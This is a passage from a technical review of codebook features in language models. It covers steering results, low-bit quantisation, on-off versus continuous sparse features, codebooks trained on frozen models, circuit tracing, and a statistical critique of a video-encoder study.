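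| Topic | No change | One code replaced | All eight replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5 | 55.0 | 75.0 |
| Football | 7.5 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| Films | 27.5 | 42.5 | 90.0 |
| Songs | 20.0 | 32.5 | 85.0 |

For football, replacing all the codes in 8 of the model's 384 heads was enough to reach 95%. However, the test only counts words, and a text qualifies as being about football if it contains the word "league". Replacing all eight of a head's codes with copies of one also creates a combination that the model never produces normally, since it always chooses eight different codes. The conference version of *Codebook Features* also reports steering the gender of pronouns.

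### One code or many

These experiments show that a language model can work when each head has a finite set of possible outputs. But choosing eight codes from 10,000 allows about 2.5 × 10²⁷ combinations, far more vectors than a single codebook could store. None of the 410-million-parameter versions in the table used fewer than eight codes. The state-machine results also suggest that using one code per feedforward block hurts performance even when that code can, in theory, carry enough bits.

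Engineers who quantise hidden layers to save memory or bandwidth also combine codes. *ASTRA* (2025) splits a transformer across several devices and sends each token's vector between them as codes. Using several codes per token gave better accuracy than using one, but took more bits. *Exploring the Potential of Ultra-Low-Bit Inference on LLM Accelerators* (2026) compresses the vectors that attention stores for earlier tokens. It replaces every two, four or eight numbers with one code from a codebook of 256, which leaves 4, 2 or 1 bits per number. This preserves accuracy better than rounding each number separately, and the difference grows as the number of bits falls. The heads with eight codes in *Codebook Features* are in the same range, with 91 bits for 64 numbers, or 1.4 bits per number.

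A codebook can also be used to train a language model without restricting its hidden layers. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) averages the hidden vectors of neighbouring tokens, quantises the average and trains the model to predict the next code. The model still receives the unquantised vectors of the earlier text, so only the target is discrete, as in wav2vec 2.0.

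### On-off codes and continuous strengths

Most researchers who look for interpretable features in language models use sparse autoencoders, whose bottleneck has only a few active directions, or features, each with a continuous strength. This raises a common worry that a feature with a clear meaning when it is strong may respond to unrelated things when it is weak, and that these weak activations could carry information that researchers miss. A code in *Codebook Features* is either on or off, so it has no weak activations.

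Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, tested whether on-off features are easier to interpret. They trained sparse autoencoders and similar models on language models with 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and in one version set every active feature to 1. Another language model then described each feature from examples and used the description to predict where the feature would be active.

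In the smaller model, on-off features scored as clearer on average, but they increased the model's loss more when they replaced its own activations. They were no longer clearer on average when Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature by how often it was active. Some on-off features were active very often, one on more than half of all tokens, and these were hard to interpret. No continuous feature was active on more than 10% of tokens. Quirke and colleagues suspect that information from weak activations had moved into these common on-off features, and they advise against on-off features for most purposes.

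They also suggest that such mixing of meanings may be impossible to remove. In their larger model, however, on-off features scored better even after weighting (0.80 against 0.66 on one of the two tests), though this was a single training run. The mixing they found still raises a question about *Codebook Features*, where a few codes in the one-layer model were also active extremely often. The paper compared neurons only with codes that looked meaningful, so the comparison can't show how clear the most common codes are.

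### Codebooks attached to frozen models

More recent work on larger language models mostly leaves the model unchanged and trains a codebook on its hidden vectors. The model never computes with the codes, so these studies show what the codes can describe but don't test which information the model could lose and still work.

In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) assigned one of about 400 codes to each token in models such as Llama 2 7B. To test whether a code mattered, they averaged the vectors of the tokens that shared it and removed that direction from the vector the model used to produce its answer. In a Qwen model that judged film reviews, this changed its confidence by 0.30, compared with 0.06 for the strongest feature of a sparse autoencoder. The gap was smaller for news topics, where the changes were 0.44 and 0.34.

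That comparison puts the sparse autoencoder at a disadvantage, because a sparse autoencoder describes a vector with many features at once and Yu and colleagues used only one. They also trained the codebook on text from the task itself, while the sparse autoencoder was a general one made in advance. They call the comparison complementary because the two methods organise information differently.

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, trained a codebook to predict a model's later layer from an earlier one. The same word can get different codes in different contexts, as "entertainment" did in one model when it appeared in a negative film review and a positive one. Fourteen people tried to guess the model's verdict on 19 reviews from clouds of words that shared a code. They were right 78% of the time, compared with 54% for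 an older clustering method. But the decoder also receives the unquantised vectors, so the codes needn't contain everything the prediction requires. Enlarging the codebook from 400 to 1,200 vectors raised the entropy of the codes only from 7.1 to 7.5 bits.

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses binary codes to estimate how much information a hidden layer holds. In a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, the estimate rose with the length of the preceding text and then levelled off, at a higher value in deeper layers. The estimate is rough because it sums the entropies of the individual bits, which is exact only when the bits are independent, and training discourages only dependence between pairs of bits.

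Codes can also help trace a circuit, the components in a model that carry out a particular task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trains a VQ-VAE on blocks of a frozen model's hidden vectors, and a similar autoencoder could assign one code to each layer. A decision tree can then find the code that best separates texts where the model performs the task from texts where it doesn't. A second tree finds the earlier code that best predicts that one, and so on back through the layers.

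The outcome depends heavily on the comparison texts. Suppose the task is to work out which of two people received a gift, and the task texts end just before a name but the comparison texts don't. The tree may then separate them using a code that means "a name comes next", which doesn't explain how the model picks the right name. Even a perfect separation is only a correlation, so researchers still have to change the activations and check whether the model's answer changes.

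### Eight codes for a video model

Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, applied the same idea to V-JEPA 2, a video encoder that learns by predicting the features of hidden parts of a clip. Liu froze the encoder and trained a codebook of eight vectors on 48 short clips of five activities. The model used five of the eight codes. Each clip has 1,568 codes, one for each small patch of space and time, and Liu summarised a clip by its most common code. The same code was the most common in all the archery clips, about 90% of the bowling clips and about 70% of the marching clips.

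Liu reports that the activities nevertheless differ significantly, with p = 0.00012 for archery against bowling. But there are ten clips per activity, and that difference comes from a single bowling clip. The test gives the published p-value if each clip is counted 16 times, once for every frame sampled from it. If each clip is counted once, Fisher's exact test shows no significant difference between archery and bowling (p = 1) or between archery and marching (p = 0.21).

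Liu takes the shared code as a sign that V-JEPA 2 represents different actions through a common physical structure. But summarising each clip by its most common code could be enough to produce the same pattern, since most patches in any clip may show background. A clip's codes can carry up to 1,568 × 3 = 4,704 bits, and the summary keeps at most 3.
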